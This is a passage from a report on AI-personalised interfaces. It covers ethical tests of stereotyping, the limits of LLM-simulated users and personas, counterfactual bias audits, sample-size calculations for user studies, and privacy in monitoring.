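On both accounts, the large text is acceptable if the system knows only the man's age, but if he has set his phone to small text, the system should follow that choice. The shop owner may mention in his request that he has sold tools online for ten years. In that case, giving him a beginner's program would disregard what he has done with his life. A program that could never offer him more would also conflict with Eidelson's requirement to leave room for future choices.

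The pink page is a harder case. If the system has no information about the woman's taste, it has not ignored any choice she made. It could have asked her, but it could also have asked before picking a neutral grey, so failing to ask cannot be the whole problem. The page seems wrong because the system used her gender to guess her taste.

One possible explanation comes from Eidelson, who argues that an act can be disrespectful solely because of what people take it to mean. He is writing about race and the US Supreme Court, but the idea fits this case well. Companies have long used pink to mark products as for women, as Excite did in Japan. A woman who gets a pink page may reasonably think that the system has put her in that category, whereas large text conveys little about what older people are supposed to care about.

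Beeghly thinks that both versions of the individual test excuse too much stereotyping. A man raised in an isolated sect might see a gay rights protest from a bus and think the protesters are degenerates. He cannot get off to learn about them, so he has not ignored any information reasonably available to him, but he still wrongs them by stereotyping them. Lippert-Rasmussen's version also fails to explain why using the information matters, since someone who ignores a fact about a cup does not wrong the cup. Beeghly concludes that treating people as individuals explains only some of what is wrong with stereotyping, and depends on more basic values such as respect.

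The bus example matters for software because a provider controls what its system can find out. A company could easily pass the individual test by collecting and asking nothing, then treating every older owner as a beginner. Asking one question about experience takes little effort for a program that someone will use for years, so the answer should count as reasonably available.

In a 2025 book, Beeghly goes further, arguing that stereotyping involves many different wrongs, which often occur together but are not all present in every case. Puddifoot (2026), in *Book Review*, finds this compelling but objects that it gives no way to settle disputes about particular cases. The five tests here have the same problem whenever they give different answers.

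### Where the tests agree and where they divide

The shop program fails all five tests if the system could have asked about the owner's experience. Even someone who thinks older people find software harder to use should object to it, because the owner loses features without knowing.

Large text passes all five tests if the page says why the text is large, the man can change it with one tap, and his phone's own setting takes priority. Without those conditions, large text is probably still accurate and relevant, but the man has not agreed to it, and the system may be overriding a choice he has already made.

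The pink page has the most mixed results on the tests. It passes on quality, fails on relevance and disclosure, and lacks good evidence. Whether it treats the woman as an individual depends on how much weight one gives to what the colour has come to mean. Someone who cares only about whether the site works may find this complaint trivial, since the woman can change the colour in a minute. But guessing pink also gains the system almost nothing. It can start with a colour it would give anyone, and if she asks for pink, none of the tests is a reason to refuse.

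## Whether simulated users can stand in for real ones

Finding out from real people whether older women like green pages, or whether men of 70 want large text, takes time and money. The cheapest substitute is a simulated user, a model told to answer or act as a described person. Someone writes the description, or has a model write it, and puts it into a persona prompt. The simulated user then rates the page, comments on it, or clicks through it.

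### Sixty shoppers looking for a jacket

*UXAgent* (2025) describes a system in which simulated users browse websites. A researcher supplies one example persona and the mix of ages, incomes or genders they want, and a model writes as many more personas as they need. Each simulated user reads a web page as text, makes a short-term plan, and clicks, types or goes back, while a slower process reflects on what the user has seen so far. Afterwards, the researcher can replay the session or interview the simulated user about it.

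The developers created 60 simulated shoppers, spread evenly across three genders and five income brackets, and told each to buy a jacket on a test site that works much like Amazon. Forty-five of them bought something, spending $57.50 on average. A session took about nine steps of eight seconds each, or a little more than a minute.

Five user-experience researchers then spent about 40 minutes each analysing these sessions as if they were running the study. One noticed a design flaw: the study counted the shoppers' actions without recording the type of action. Most noticed that non-binary shoppers bought less often. One suspected that the shop had few unisex jackets, and found an agent that had searched for one, opened a women's jacket and left without buying. A shortage of unisex jackets would be a real fault, and anyone could confirm it by searching the shop. The lower purchase rate is much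 weaker evidence, because the model may have assumed that non-binary people will not buy a women's jacket.

The five researchers found the simulated sessions unlike those of real people, partly because they were so detailed, but still useful for planning. One said it is hard to find even five or ten people for a pilot study. The developers did not compare their agents with human shoppers. They recommend using the system to improve a study before real participants take part, not to replace those participants.

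UXAgent also has a more basic limitation for checking personalised interfaces, because its software strips out the styling code before the agent reads the page. The agent gets the text, buttons and forms, but not the colours or type sizes, so it could not tell a pink page from a blue one or notice text that was too small. Researchers can show the agent pictures in the interview afterwards, but this tests its comments on a picture rather than its use of the page.

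### FocusGen's simulated focus group

*FocusGen* (Choi, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used simulated people to widen a designer's range of ideas. The system has a bank of 1,000 personas, with demographic details drawn from US census data. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, writes a life story for each persona and then answers interview questions about taste as that persona. Mia, for example, is a 29-year-old insurance worker from New Mexico who wants a bedroom with one sage green wall and the rest white. An image generator draws what each persona asked for, and the persona criticises the picture and requests changes, up to five versions in all. The designer gets a gallery with one picture per persona.

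The gallery was more varied than the one a generic assistant produced with the same procedure. Across five design tasks, the average distance between pictures, measured by an image-comparison model, was 0.12 for the generic assistant and 0.19 for the personas. The gain was smallest for interface designs (0.22 to 0.29) and largest for interiors (0.05 to 0.14). Twenty people compared the sets and also tended to find the personas' pictures more diverse. Choi and colleagues point out that the personas' prompts were also much longer and more varied, which could explain some of the gain whatever the personas were like.

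Real people still produced more variety. When 23 people answered one open question about their preferences, the average distance between pictures based on their answers was 0.26, compared with 0.19 for simulated people. The gap was modest for interfaces (0.34 and 0.29), but the real people's logos were about twice as varied. Matching this variety would also not be enough for a designer, because simulated people could disagree among themselves as much as real people do while wanting quite different things.

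A separate test checked more directly whether the agents judge like the people they represent. In it, 27 people each ranked a series of pictures, and an agent built from each person's actual background and preferences ranked the same series. People preferred the revised pictures to the first attempt, but the correlation between their rankings and their agents' was only 0.26, which could easily be chance in a group this small.

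Choi and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that pictures made for one persona suit that persona better than pictures made for someone else, or that the personas' tastes represent those of any real group. The first point would be easy to test by asking people to choose between pictures made from their own profile and pictures made from a stranger's.

Sixteen creative professionals tried FocusGen, and many liked it. One participant, an industrial design student, called it a good way "to understand how people think without directly conducting user research". The student had asked the agents about a jacket and received consistent answers, such as dark tones and long sleeves. That consistency may have made the answers look reliable, but agents that share one underlying model can easily agree with each other and still be wrong.

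A more troubling case involved a mascot for a beauty fair. When two participants added agents of another gender, robots appeared among the designs for the first time, which delighted the participants. The robots may have come from a stereotype in the model. Choi and colleagues had expected designers to filter out stereotypes, but they now think surprise makes a stereotype more attractive because it feels like a discovery. They suggest that the software warn designers when an idea comes mostly from one demographic group, so that designers try it with other groups before adopting it.

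### How models play members of a group

The agents in these systems start from demographic labels. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, argue that the way models learn makes such labels unreliable. People writing online rarely state their demographics. When a text mentions that someone is blind, for example, the writer is often sighted. A model told to speak as a blind person may therefore imitate what sighted people imagine about blind people.

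The researchers tested this with 3,200 participants and 16 identities in the United States. Members of each group answered questions as themselves, while outsiders answered as they imagined members would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, answered in the role of each identity. The researchers then used six measures of similarity to check whether each model's answers were closer to those of members or outsiders.

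Asked what life in America is like for their group, simulated people with impaired vision gave answers significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to real members' answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. The same was true in 16 comparisons for non-binary people and 23 for White people. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it wrote about not being able to see the crowds at the border. The effect did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic, where identity made little difference to the answers, real or simulated.

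The models' answers for a group were also more alike than those of its real members. In 100 answers to a question, the two GPT models typically covered only three of the five positions on a scale. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, did not solve this, because GPT-4 wrote nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's.

For accessibility, misportrayal is probably the more serious fault. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson compare simulating disabled people to the older practice of blindfolding sighted participants, who do not use things the way blind people do. A simulated blind user might praise a page for long descriptions of every picture, when a real one would want to skip them.

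### Does it help to know more about the person?

These models are old, and they were given only a label. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how much it helps to give a model more information, and its revised results use a current model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults about their lives and views for about two hours each. The participants also completed surveys and answered the same questions again two weeks later. The model then predicted each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes.

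| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample, for everyone | 59.3% |
| A short paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Given demographic facts about a person, one of the best models available did hardly better than giving the most common answer every time. The paragraphs people wrote about themselves did no better, even though they were true, unlike the invented life stories in FocusGen. These results are a serious problem for the persona prompts that most systems use. But the interviews helped a great deal, and together with the surveys they brought the model within seven percentage points of people's own consistency.

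The extra information also roughly halved most of the distortions the researchers measured, including the tendency to make people too alike. But it did not improve predictions of what people did in economic games with real money. The average error was 0.27 with demographic facts alone and 0.29 with all the information, compared with 0.21 for people's own repeated choices. Using a page is also behaviour, so simulated users that predict people's opinions well may not predict how they use a page.

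Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, had much less success. A digital twin is a simulation of one particular person, and theirs drew on each person's answers to more than 500 questions. The researchers ran 19 new studies with the same people, on subjects from politics to luxury goods, and compared 164 results with the twins' answers. The twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect, and simulations based on demographic facts scored 0.746. A model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

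The twins were slightly better at predicting how people differed. The correlation between their answers and real people's answers averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographic simulations. A correlation of 0.20 is still low, so if 100 people rated a new page, their twins' ratings would only faintly indicate who liked it most.

The two results can be reconciled because the studies asked about different things. Park and colleagues predicted broad social attitudes, which are related to what people discuss in a life interview, even after the researchers removed questions that overlapped with it. Peng, Gui and colleagues asked about new and often unusual situations. Judging a menu layout is probably more like the second case. As Hu and Collier found with other judgements, personal information helps a model only when it is related to what the model has to predict.

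The closest evidence on interfaces is also discouraging. In the study of 20 people and 600 pairs of screens, GPT-5.2 predicted people's choices only modestly better than chance, even though it was given some of their judgements of similar screens. A persona prompt normally contains less useful information than that.

Predicting groups may be easier than predicting individuals. According to *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), a system trained on European surveys got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. On unseen questions from the same families of surveys, about 4.5% of its answers would have had to change to match the real ones, compared with about 5.6% when using the national figure. These are good results, but they depend on a large stock of survey data, and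 nothing comparable exists for taste in interfaces.

A simulated panel can match the percentages found among real users even if its individual members are unrealistic, a problem named in the title of *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026). For example, the panel could have the right number of people who need large type and the right number who like dense pages, but the wrong number who are in both groups. Designers need to know how many are in both because those people are the hardest to satisfy.

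### Personas that start from real data

Models may be more reliable at summarising what users said than at inventing users. Shin, Hedderich and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Human–AI Workflows for Generating Personas*, tried three ways of dividing the work between people and GPT-4. In the first, the model did everything. In the second, a person chose which characteristics mattered and the model grouped the users by them. In the third, a person also grouped the users, with help from clustering software, and the model only wrote up each group as a persona.

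In the main comparison, 20 designers each wrote two personas based on 20 real people's survey answers about courses on AI. They then rated personas by other designers and by the second and third methods, without knowing which was which. The third method's personas did about as well as the designers' and were closer in wording and meaning to the survey answers. When the model did the grouping, designers found the personas less complete, and the model tended to pick out the two extremes, people who loved AI and people who feared it.

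Shin and colleagues then told the model to use more emotional language, link each persona's motives to their background and stress the most common traits. Another 31 user researchers rated these personas above the designers' for consistency, usefulness and empathy, but the new personas were no closer to the survey data than the earlier ones. A persona can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. Nobody asked the 20 survey respondents whether they recognised themselves in the personas.

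Research on generated personas often lacks a clear account of how the personas were evaluated. Amin, Salminen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 81 articles in *Creating and Evaluating Personas Using Generative AI*, presented at the CHI conference in 2026, and found that 37 described no clear evaluation. Of the other 44, 17 evaluated the persona's description, for example by asking whether it seemed clear and credible, and 16 evaluated how the persona behaved. About a third of the 81 articles used only synthetic data, and 70 used OpenAI's GPT models.

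Comparing personas with outside data can reveal errors that a credibility rating would miss. In one study the review describes, 72% of generated technology professionals had attended elite universities, compared with under 9% of real ones on LinkedIn, though each persona might have looked believable by itself.

### When one model designs the page and plays the user

Amin and colleagues also found articles in which the same model wrote the personas and judged them. They call this circularity, and it is a particular danger for personalised interfaces. In the website experiment, models often gave older women green pages. Suppose a company asks the model that designed such a page to play 100 older women, and 90 of them approve of the green. This would be weak evidence that real older women like it, because the same assumption may have produced both the design and the answers.

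Bayes' rule shows why this adds nothing. Let L mean that most older women like green pages, and N that most do not. A test changes the odds of L as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(approval | L) ÷ P(approval | N)

If the simulated women approve because the model already assumes that women like green, they are equally likely to approve whether or not most real women like it. The probability of approval might be 0.9 in both cases, a ratio of 1, so their approval would not change the odds that most women like green. A good sample of real women might approve with probability 0.9 if most women like green and 0.1 if most do not, so their approval would multiply those odds by nine. The model's assumption may come from real evidence in its training data, but the company already used that evidence when it let the model choose green.

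Amin and colleagues recommend checking personas with at least two different AI systems. This can catch one model's peculiarities, but not the assumptions that models share. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek come from different companies but shared many assumptions about websites for older people. A simulated user based on one might well have approved the other's design.

The circularity can also begin earlier, in the data. For their first experiment, Shin and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write 20 survey answers and GPT-4 to turn them into personas. GPT-4 also provided one of the four scores for how well the personas matched the answers. Using synthetic answers was reasonable for comparing workflows, because the researchers needed to know the right answer and had set the respondents' ages and family plans. Such answers would tell a designer very little about what real people want from a public service, so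 the later experiments with real respondents matter more.

This problem mostly doesn't affect the search for faults, because faults can be checked on the page. If a simulated shopper presses a button and nothing happens, the button is broken, even if the model's assumptions about shoppers are wrong. A claim that older people would find the button confusing can't be checked this way.

### Uses that the evidence supports

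Simulated users are well suited to looking for faults that a person can then confirm, such as dead links, missing labels and steps that lead nowhere. They are also useful for rehearsing a study, as the researchers who tried UXAgent did. In both uses, a false alarm wastes a few minutes. A test that finds no faults is weaker evidence that the interface works, because an agent that reads the page's code may get through a screen that a person with shaky hands could not.

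Simulated users can also help designers think of more options, even without demographic labels. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson compared personas based on sensitive traits (race, gender, age and disability) with personas based on other things, including star signs and short random descriptions of someone's pets and favourite food. All four models could produce their widest range of answers without the sensitive traits. A tool like FocusGen could therefore probably avoid prompts that invite gender stereotypes and still keep much of its variety. Designers would still have to treat the results as suggestions to test with real people.

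Turning real interviews or surveys into personas is reasonable too, if a person decides how to group the users and can trace each claim back to what someone said. Letting designers chat with the finished persona is riskier. Shin and colleagues warn that the model may give answers with no basis in the data, and that designers may come to rely on the persona instead of asking users.

The evidence does not support using simulated users to decide which version a group prefers, or to show that a personalised page is free of stereotypes. Replacing people with simulations may not save much either. In the digital-twin study, the twins' average answer typically missed the real average by about a third of a standard deviation, which the researchers compare to the error from asking ten people. Asking more people would reduce that error (see "How to test a personalised interface with the people it is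 for"), but adding thousands more twins would not help much, because most of the twins' error comes from the model's bias rather than the sample size.

Teams are most tempted to simulate people who are hard to recruit, such as older adults and disabled people, but the results for impaired vision suggest that models may portray some of them especially badly. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson accept simulation as a supplement when a study would cost too much or distress its participants. A team that can find only five blind participants could first use simulated users to find broken links and fix them, so that the participants can spend their time on whether the page suits them.

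## How to test a personalised interface with the people it is for

The easiest test of a personalised interface is a counterfactual audit, which needs no participants and shows whether a model makes different pages for different groups. If it does, people from those groups need to judge the pages, because simulated users can find a broken button but can't reliably predict which page a group prefers. The average result can be good even when some people are worse off, and some problems appear only with daily use.

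### The counterfactual audit

An auditor writes one request, adds a cue about the user, and changes only that cue between runs. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), each of 11 invented people had three variants, each of which changed only the person's location, age or gender. If a variant had changed both age and location, the auditors could not have told which change had affected the results.

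Some cues to culture normally appear together, such as writing in Korean and saying that you live in Korea. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) separates these cues in an audit of three models by testing four combinations of language and stated country. If the answers change when only the language changes, the model is responding to the language; if they don't, it is probably relying on the stated country. An audit also needs a version with no cues, to show which group's page departs from the model's usual design.

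The auditor then repeats every request, because a model can write quite different pages from the same prompt. Entezami and Endres repeated each request ten times. They used the models' ordinary chat services, which are closer to what users get than the programming interface. The cross-cultural audit instead turned off the models' randomness and recorded their exact versions so that other researchers could reproduce the answers. But if a product runs with randomness on, its users will see pages that the auditor never saw.

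Pages have many features to compare, so some will differ by chance. If an auditor tests 20 unrelated features that do not really differ, each at the 5% significance level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Entezami and Endres dealt with this by using the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It starts from p-values, each of which is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the groups really got the same treatment. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k for which

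p(k) ≤ (k ÷ m) × 0.05

The differences ranked 1 to k count as findings. Suppose an audit of five features gives p-values of 0.003, 0.012, 0.041, 0.20 and 0.60. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so only the first two differences count. The third would have passed, with a limit of 0.05, if the auditor had tested nothing else.

People often mistake a difference between interfaces for harm. A page in Arabic differs from the same page in English, but it is much better for someone who reads only Arabic. It is also easy to miss harm when everyone gets the same interface. If a model gives everyone tiny type, an audit will find no difference between age groups, even though many older users cannot read the page.

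### Why an audit needs several cues

An audit that signals the user's group in only one way can get even the direction of a difference between groups wrong. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14.8 million requests to GPT-5.2 and two small open models. The requests were for advice on whether to see a doctor, what salary to ask for, or whether something that had happened to the user was illegal. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender.

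The researchers signalled race in four ways: a first name in the model's memory, an explicit note there such as "User is a Black male", an earlier conversation, and a request rewritten in African American Vernacular English. They measured how each cue changed the answers compared with the same requests without a cue. The kind of cue affected the answers more than the group did. The changes had an average correlation of 0.66 when two kinds of cue signalled the same group, while the correlation was 0.98 when the same kind of cue signalled different groups.

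Tonneau and colleagues then compared answers to Black and White users for each of the nine combinations of model and task. In eight of them, one cue gave Black users more "yes" answers or higher salaries than White users, while another cue did the reverse, and chance could not easily explain either result. Cues also conflicted in this way for gender in eight combinations. If the direction most cues agreed on was correct, an auditor using a single cue would have got the direction wrong 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender.

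One reason is that models detect some cues much more often than others. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified 99.3% of the users whose memory listed them as Black, but only 9.7% of those who wrote in dialect and under 2% of those whose only cue was an earlier conversation. Cues also change other features of a request, such as sentence complexity, and this helped predict the answers in all nine combinations. One of the small models, OLMo 2, never guessed that a user writing in dialect was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other models'. It may have been responding to the wording without inferring race.

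The direction most cues agree on may be wrong, and many of the differences were small. The study covered only short answers about race and gender in the United States, so reversals may be more or less common in page designs. But Weeber and colleagues, who covered more models and tasks, also found that conclusions depend on the cue.

This is a reason to be cautious about the audit of 800 websites, which relied on a stated name and age, though few real users begin a request with either. An audit of a product with memory should also test what happens when the age is stored in memory, and when an earlier chat about retirement implies it. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the results for each cue separately, because an average could hide an effect that reverses from one cue to another.

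### A blind comparison across groups

Suppose an audit finds that a model gives older women green pages and young men dark blue ones. People from both groups then compare three unlabelled versions in random order: the one for their own group, the one for the other group, and the shared default the model made without any cue about the user.

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Each group prefers its own version to both of the others | The adaptation helps |
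| Each group prefers its own version to the other group's, but likes the default at least as much | The label is informative, but the default is good enough |
| Both groups prefer the same adapted version | That version would make a better default |
| Neither group prefers its own version to the other group's | The adaptation contains no useful information about either group |

The other group's version is essential, but the MOCCA speed test did not include one, such as an email adapted for German readers. Tenzer and colleagues followed good practice by randomising the order of their translated emails and never showing two versions of the same email in a row. But without the other group's version, they cannot rule out that their Japanese participants liked the adapted emails for a politeness that readers anywhere would appreciate.

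An early experiment came closer to the full design. Faiola and Matei (2006), in *Cultural Cognitive Style and Web Design*, had one American and one Chinese designer each build a website about business training. Chinese and American students in the United States each used one of the sites, in their own language and without knowing where its designer came from, to look up answers to six questions. Both groups were faster with the site by the designer from their own country on the first four questions, but not on the last two.

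This is better evidence for cultural adaptation than a comparison with a single default, because a site that was better overall would have been faster for both groups. But each designer laid out the text in their own language before it was translated, so each layout may have suited that language rather than that culture. Only 53 of the 171 people who visited the test site finished, and those who gave up may have struggled most. The experiment did not compare the sites with a shared default or report which site people preferred.

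Participants should not know which version is personalised. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues gave people word puzzles and told some of them that an AI was adjusting the difficulty to suit them, though nothing was adapting. In the first experiment, with 369 people, those who were told this expected to do better. In the second, with 100 people, participants also rated their performance higher when they believed the AI was helping, but their error rate did not change significantly. A label such as "designed for you" could easily have the same effect.

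The same problem affects tests of interfaces that users adjust. Kosch and colleagues describe a study in which people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings, even though the settings did nothing.

Participants may still be able to guess whom each page is for after the labels are removed, such as when one page lists knitting and another lists web development. Every version should therefore have the same text unless the researchers are testing the text itself.

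Using only one page for each version is probably the easiest mistake to make in a comparison like this. Pages that one model makes from the same prompt can vary a lot in quality, as the Warsaw chat screens showed. If the page for older women happens to be good and the one for young men poor, both groups will prefer the older women's page for reasons unrelated to age or gender. Researchers can avoid this by picking several pages of each kind at random from the audit.

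### Measuring speed and errors too

People do not always prefer the version they use best, as Findlater and McGrenere found with their static menu. *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (Hornbæk and Law, 2007) used raw data from 73 studies of software to measure how closely performance and satisfaction are related. The correlation between speed and satisfaction was about 0.20, so satisfaction accounts for only about 4% of the variation in speed. The correlation between accuracy and satisfaction was about 0.16.

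Hornbæk and Law cite a more encouraging earlier review of 57 studies. In about three-quarters of cases, people preferred the system they performed best with. Both results can be true, because the earlier review compared overall results for each system, while Hornbæk and Law mostly compared individual results. A test that measures only preference will therefore often pick the right version for a group, but it is weak evidence of whether a particular person works well with that version.

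When the measures disagree, which one matters more should depend on the purpose of the page. On a pension page, a mistake can cost someone money, so a version that people like slightly less but use more accurately is better. On a personal website, the owner's preference should normally count for more than saving a few seconds.

### How many people a comparison needs

Small studies often miss real preferences. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a preference that does not exist, which is the significance level, and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does, which is the power. Suppose that 60% of older women prefer the page made for them to the one made for young men, and that each participant chooses once. To tell this from an even split, a study needs this many women:

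n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)]²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. The answer is about 194.

This would not show that older women differ from anyone else. If 60% of young men also choose the green page, it is equally popular with both groups. If 60% of one group and 50% of the other choose green, it takes about 387 people in each group to show that the groups differ, because both percentages are uncertain. A larger difference takes fewer people to detect, about 97 in each group if the figures are 60% and 40%, as in the earlier example of dense and sparse layouts.

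Researchers can reduce these numbers by asking each person to judge several pairs. Ten judgements by one person provide less information than ten by different people, because someone who likes one green page will probably like the next. If each person judges m pairs, and the correlation between one person's judgements is ρ, then

people needed = n × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ] ÷ m

With ten judgements each and a correlation of 0.1, the study of older women needs 194 × 1.9 ÷ 10, or about 37 people. The comparison of two groups needs about 74 in each instead of 387. Both studies need more people if individual tastes are more stable. With a correlation of 0.3, the study of older women needs about 72.

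Extra judgements from each person also help less and less. With a correlation of 0.1, a study needs at least 20 people to detect a 60% preference this reliably, no matter how many pages each person judges. The live study by Peng and colleagues had 12 participants.

A study that finds no significant preference may have been too small to detect one. If 30 people split evenly between two pages, the true share who prefer either page could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. If 194 people split evenly, the range is about 43% to 57%, which rules out a strong preference on average. A company should therefore drop an adaptation for lack of a preference only if the study was large enough to detect a preference that would matter.

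### Who does badly within each group

Even a large study can mislead if it reports only averages. Suppose 100 people over 65 try a page that a model has simplified for them. Ninety finish a task 12 seconds faster than with the default, but ten take a minute longer because the simpler menu hides something they need. The average time falls by 4.8 seconds, so the page looks like an improvement.

The results should therefore include the spread of times and errors, and describe the people who did worst. They should also count those who gave up. If researchers leave these people out because they have no finishing time, the page will look better as more people abandon it.

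However, someone will always be the slowest, and one slow result may be due to chance. If several of the slowest people have something in common, such as using the phone with one hand, researchers should test that explanation with new participants before changing the page.

Random recruitment can easily miss the people most likely to have trouble. If 5% of a group has a tremor, a random sample of 37 has a 15% chance of including no one with a tremor. Researchers can recruit such people deliberately, then weight their answers by their share of the group when calculating the overall average.

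Studies of generated interfaces often draw on a much narrower range of people. *DuetUI* (2025) reports a test with 24 people aged 18 to 31, recruited through campus social media. In *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026), the participants who used generative AI to design screens about their own health were mainly students and young adults, though older people have more health problems to track.

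Researchers who recruit by category also find only the differences they thought of in advance. They can find others by asking an open question, such as "What should a designer know about you?" A man of 70 might say that he shares his phone with his wife or reads Polish more easily than English, and either fact would be more useful to a designer than his age.

### Involving people in the design

In participatory design, the people who will use a product help decide what it should be like, instead of only judging finished versions. Reinecke and Bernstein used a simple form of this when they had students build a to-do list from paper parts. The students' choices showed that MOCCA's rules did not work in Rwanda, and gave the researchers better ones. But the students could pick only from versions the researchers had prepared, so they could not ask for a feature the researchers had not thought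 of.

*Bridging the Cognitive Gap* (2026) describes a process that involved people earlier. Before building a chatbot for a community of older adults, the researchers interviewed two members of the community's board and three residents. Thirty-five residents then tried the chatbot in a 90-minute workshop, answered surveys before and after, and did tasks while the researchers watched. This can show which steps people find difficult, but not whether the chatbot suits older people better than younger ones, because everyone was from the same community.

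Participants should also judge personalisation based on their own information. For *Creating Opportunities* (2025), four Americans aged 60 to 70 helped design an exercise app in individual sessions of about two hours. They tested its personalised chatbot using invented profiles of older adults, which included goals and health problems. This protected their privacy, but it meant they could judge only whether the advice seemed sensible, not whether it suited them.

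When participants design by giving instructions to a model, it is hard to tell which parts of the design they wanted and which the model added, as *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* points out. A woman who asks for "a calm page" and gets a green one may keep the green without having any view on it. If researchers count the colour as her choice, they will mistake the model's assumption for evidence about her taste. They can reduce this risk by saving every prompt and version, then asking her to explain particular features.

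A few participants may not represent their group. Those with the time and confidence to join a workshop may differ from the rest of the group, and one talkative person can change what the others say. A workshop is a good way to discover problems, but a larger sample is needed to estimate how common they are.

### Monitoring after release

After release, a company can record how often people undo an adaptation, for example by shrinking enlarged text, and compare the rates between groups. It should also record how long they take to do so. The analysis should account for the many people who will never undo the change, because a simple average of the times would leave them out.

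Murphy-Hill, Elizondo and colleagues (2024), in *GenderMag Improves Discoverability in the Field, Especially for Women*, solved the same problem at Google when they studied a button that lets programmers suggest changes to a colleague's code. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. If a programmer has not found the button, the method counts the time they need to find it as at least as long as the time they were observed.

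With the original design, women were 18% less likely than men to discover the button at any given point. A team had predicted this kind of problem by going through the task with the GenderMag personas. It then gave the button a text label, added it in a second place where people needed it, and changed "Save" to the less final "Save suggestion". With the new design, both women and men were about 2.4 times as likely to find the button as men had been before.

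The figures cover more than 52,000 employees, far more than any other interface test described here. They are good evidence that using the same design for everyone can remove a gap between women and men. But the old and new versions were in use at different times, so something else may have contributed to the improvement. The researchers could not run both versions side by side because maintaining two systems for years was impractical.

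A company that generates its pages can run such an experiment more easily, by giving a small random share of users the shared default. Suppose 8% of older users given enlarged text shrink it, while 30% of older users given the default text enlarge it. The larger text is then probably the better starting point. The 8% alone would be hard to interpret, because people who would prefer smaller text may not notice the change, may not know how to undo it, or may stop using the product. The main danger of monitoring is mistaking their inaction for satisfaction, so the company should also compare how many people in each group leave.

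Monitoring results also go out of date when the provider replaces the model. An audit takes little enough work to repeat after each replacement. If the new pages differ from the old ones in new ways, the company needs to run the blind comparison again.

### The privacy cost of knowing the group

A company cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. Murphy-Hill and colleagues got employees' gender from Google's personnel records after an internal privacy group had reviewed the project. The records listed only men and women, so the study could not show how non-binary employees fared. Most companies have no such records for their customers.

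Another way to compare groups is by users' perceived race, as Airbnb does. An outside partner records what race American users' profile photos and first names suggest. Airbnb says it removes the information linking these judgements to an account before its own team sees them. According to Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024), guests perceived to be Black succeeded in 91.4% of booking attempts in 2021, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived to be White. By 2023, the figures were 94.8% and 96.2%, narrowing the gap from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4.

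Airbnb made several changes during this period, such as letting more guests book without the host's approval, and it has an interest in reporting success, so it is unclear how much each change helped. But without the monitoring, the company would not have known the size of the gap.

This method suits Airbnb because hosts also judge guests by their photos and names. It would be less suitable for checking whether a page meets someone's needs, because a stranger's guess about a person's race is a poor guide to what language they read or how well they see. It also intrudes on people's privacy, even without account details, because someone still has to look at their faces and classify them by race.

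EU law now gives companies more room for this kind of monitoring. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the EU's AI Act and came into force on 27 July 2026, extends the legal basis for using sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and reduce bias, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) adds that this applies to providers of high-risk systems and, with strict safeguards, to companies that provide or use other AI systems. The change matters mainly for data on ethnicity and health, not age or gender.

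For many products, asking a sample of volunteers for their age, language or disability would be less intrusive than classifying every user. But volunteers may differ from other users, and reporting results for small groups can still compromise privacy. If only three blind people in a town use a service, publishing their undo rate could reveal what each of them did. A company can combine results from several towns or wait for more data, but then it will take longer to notice that its pages do not work for blind users.
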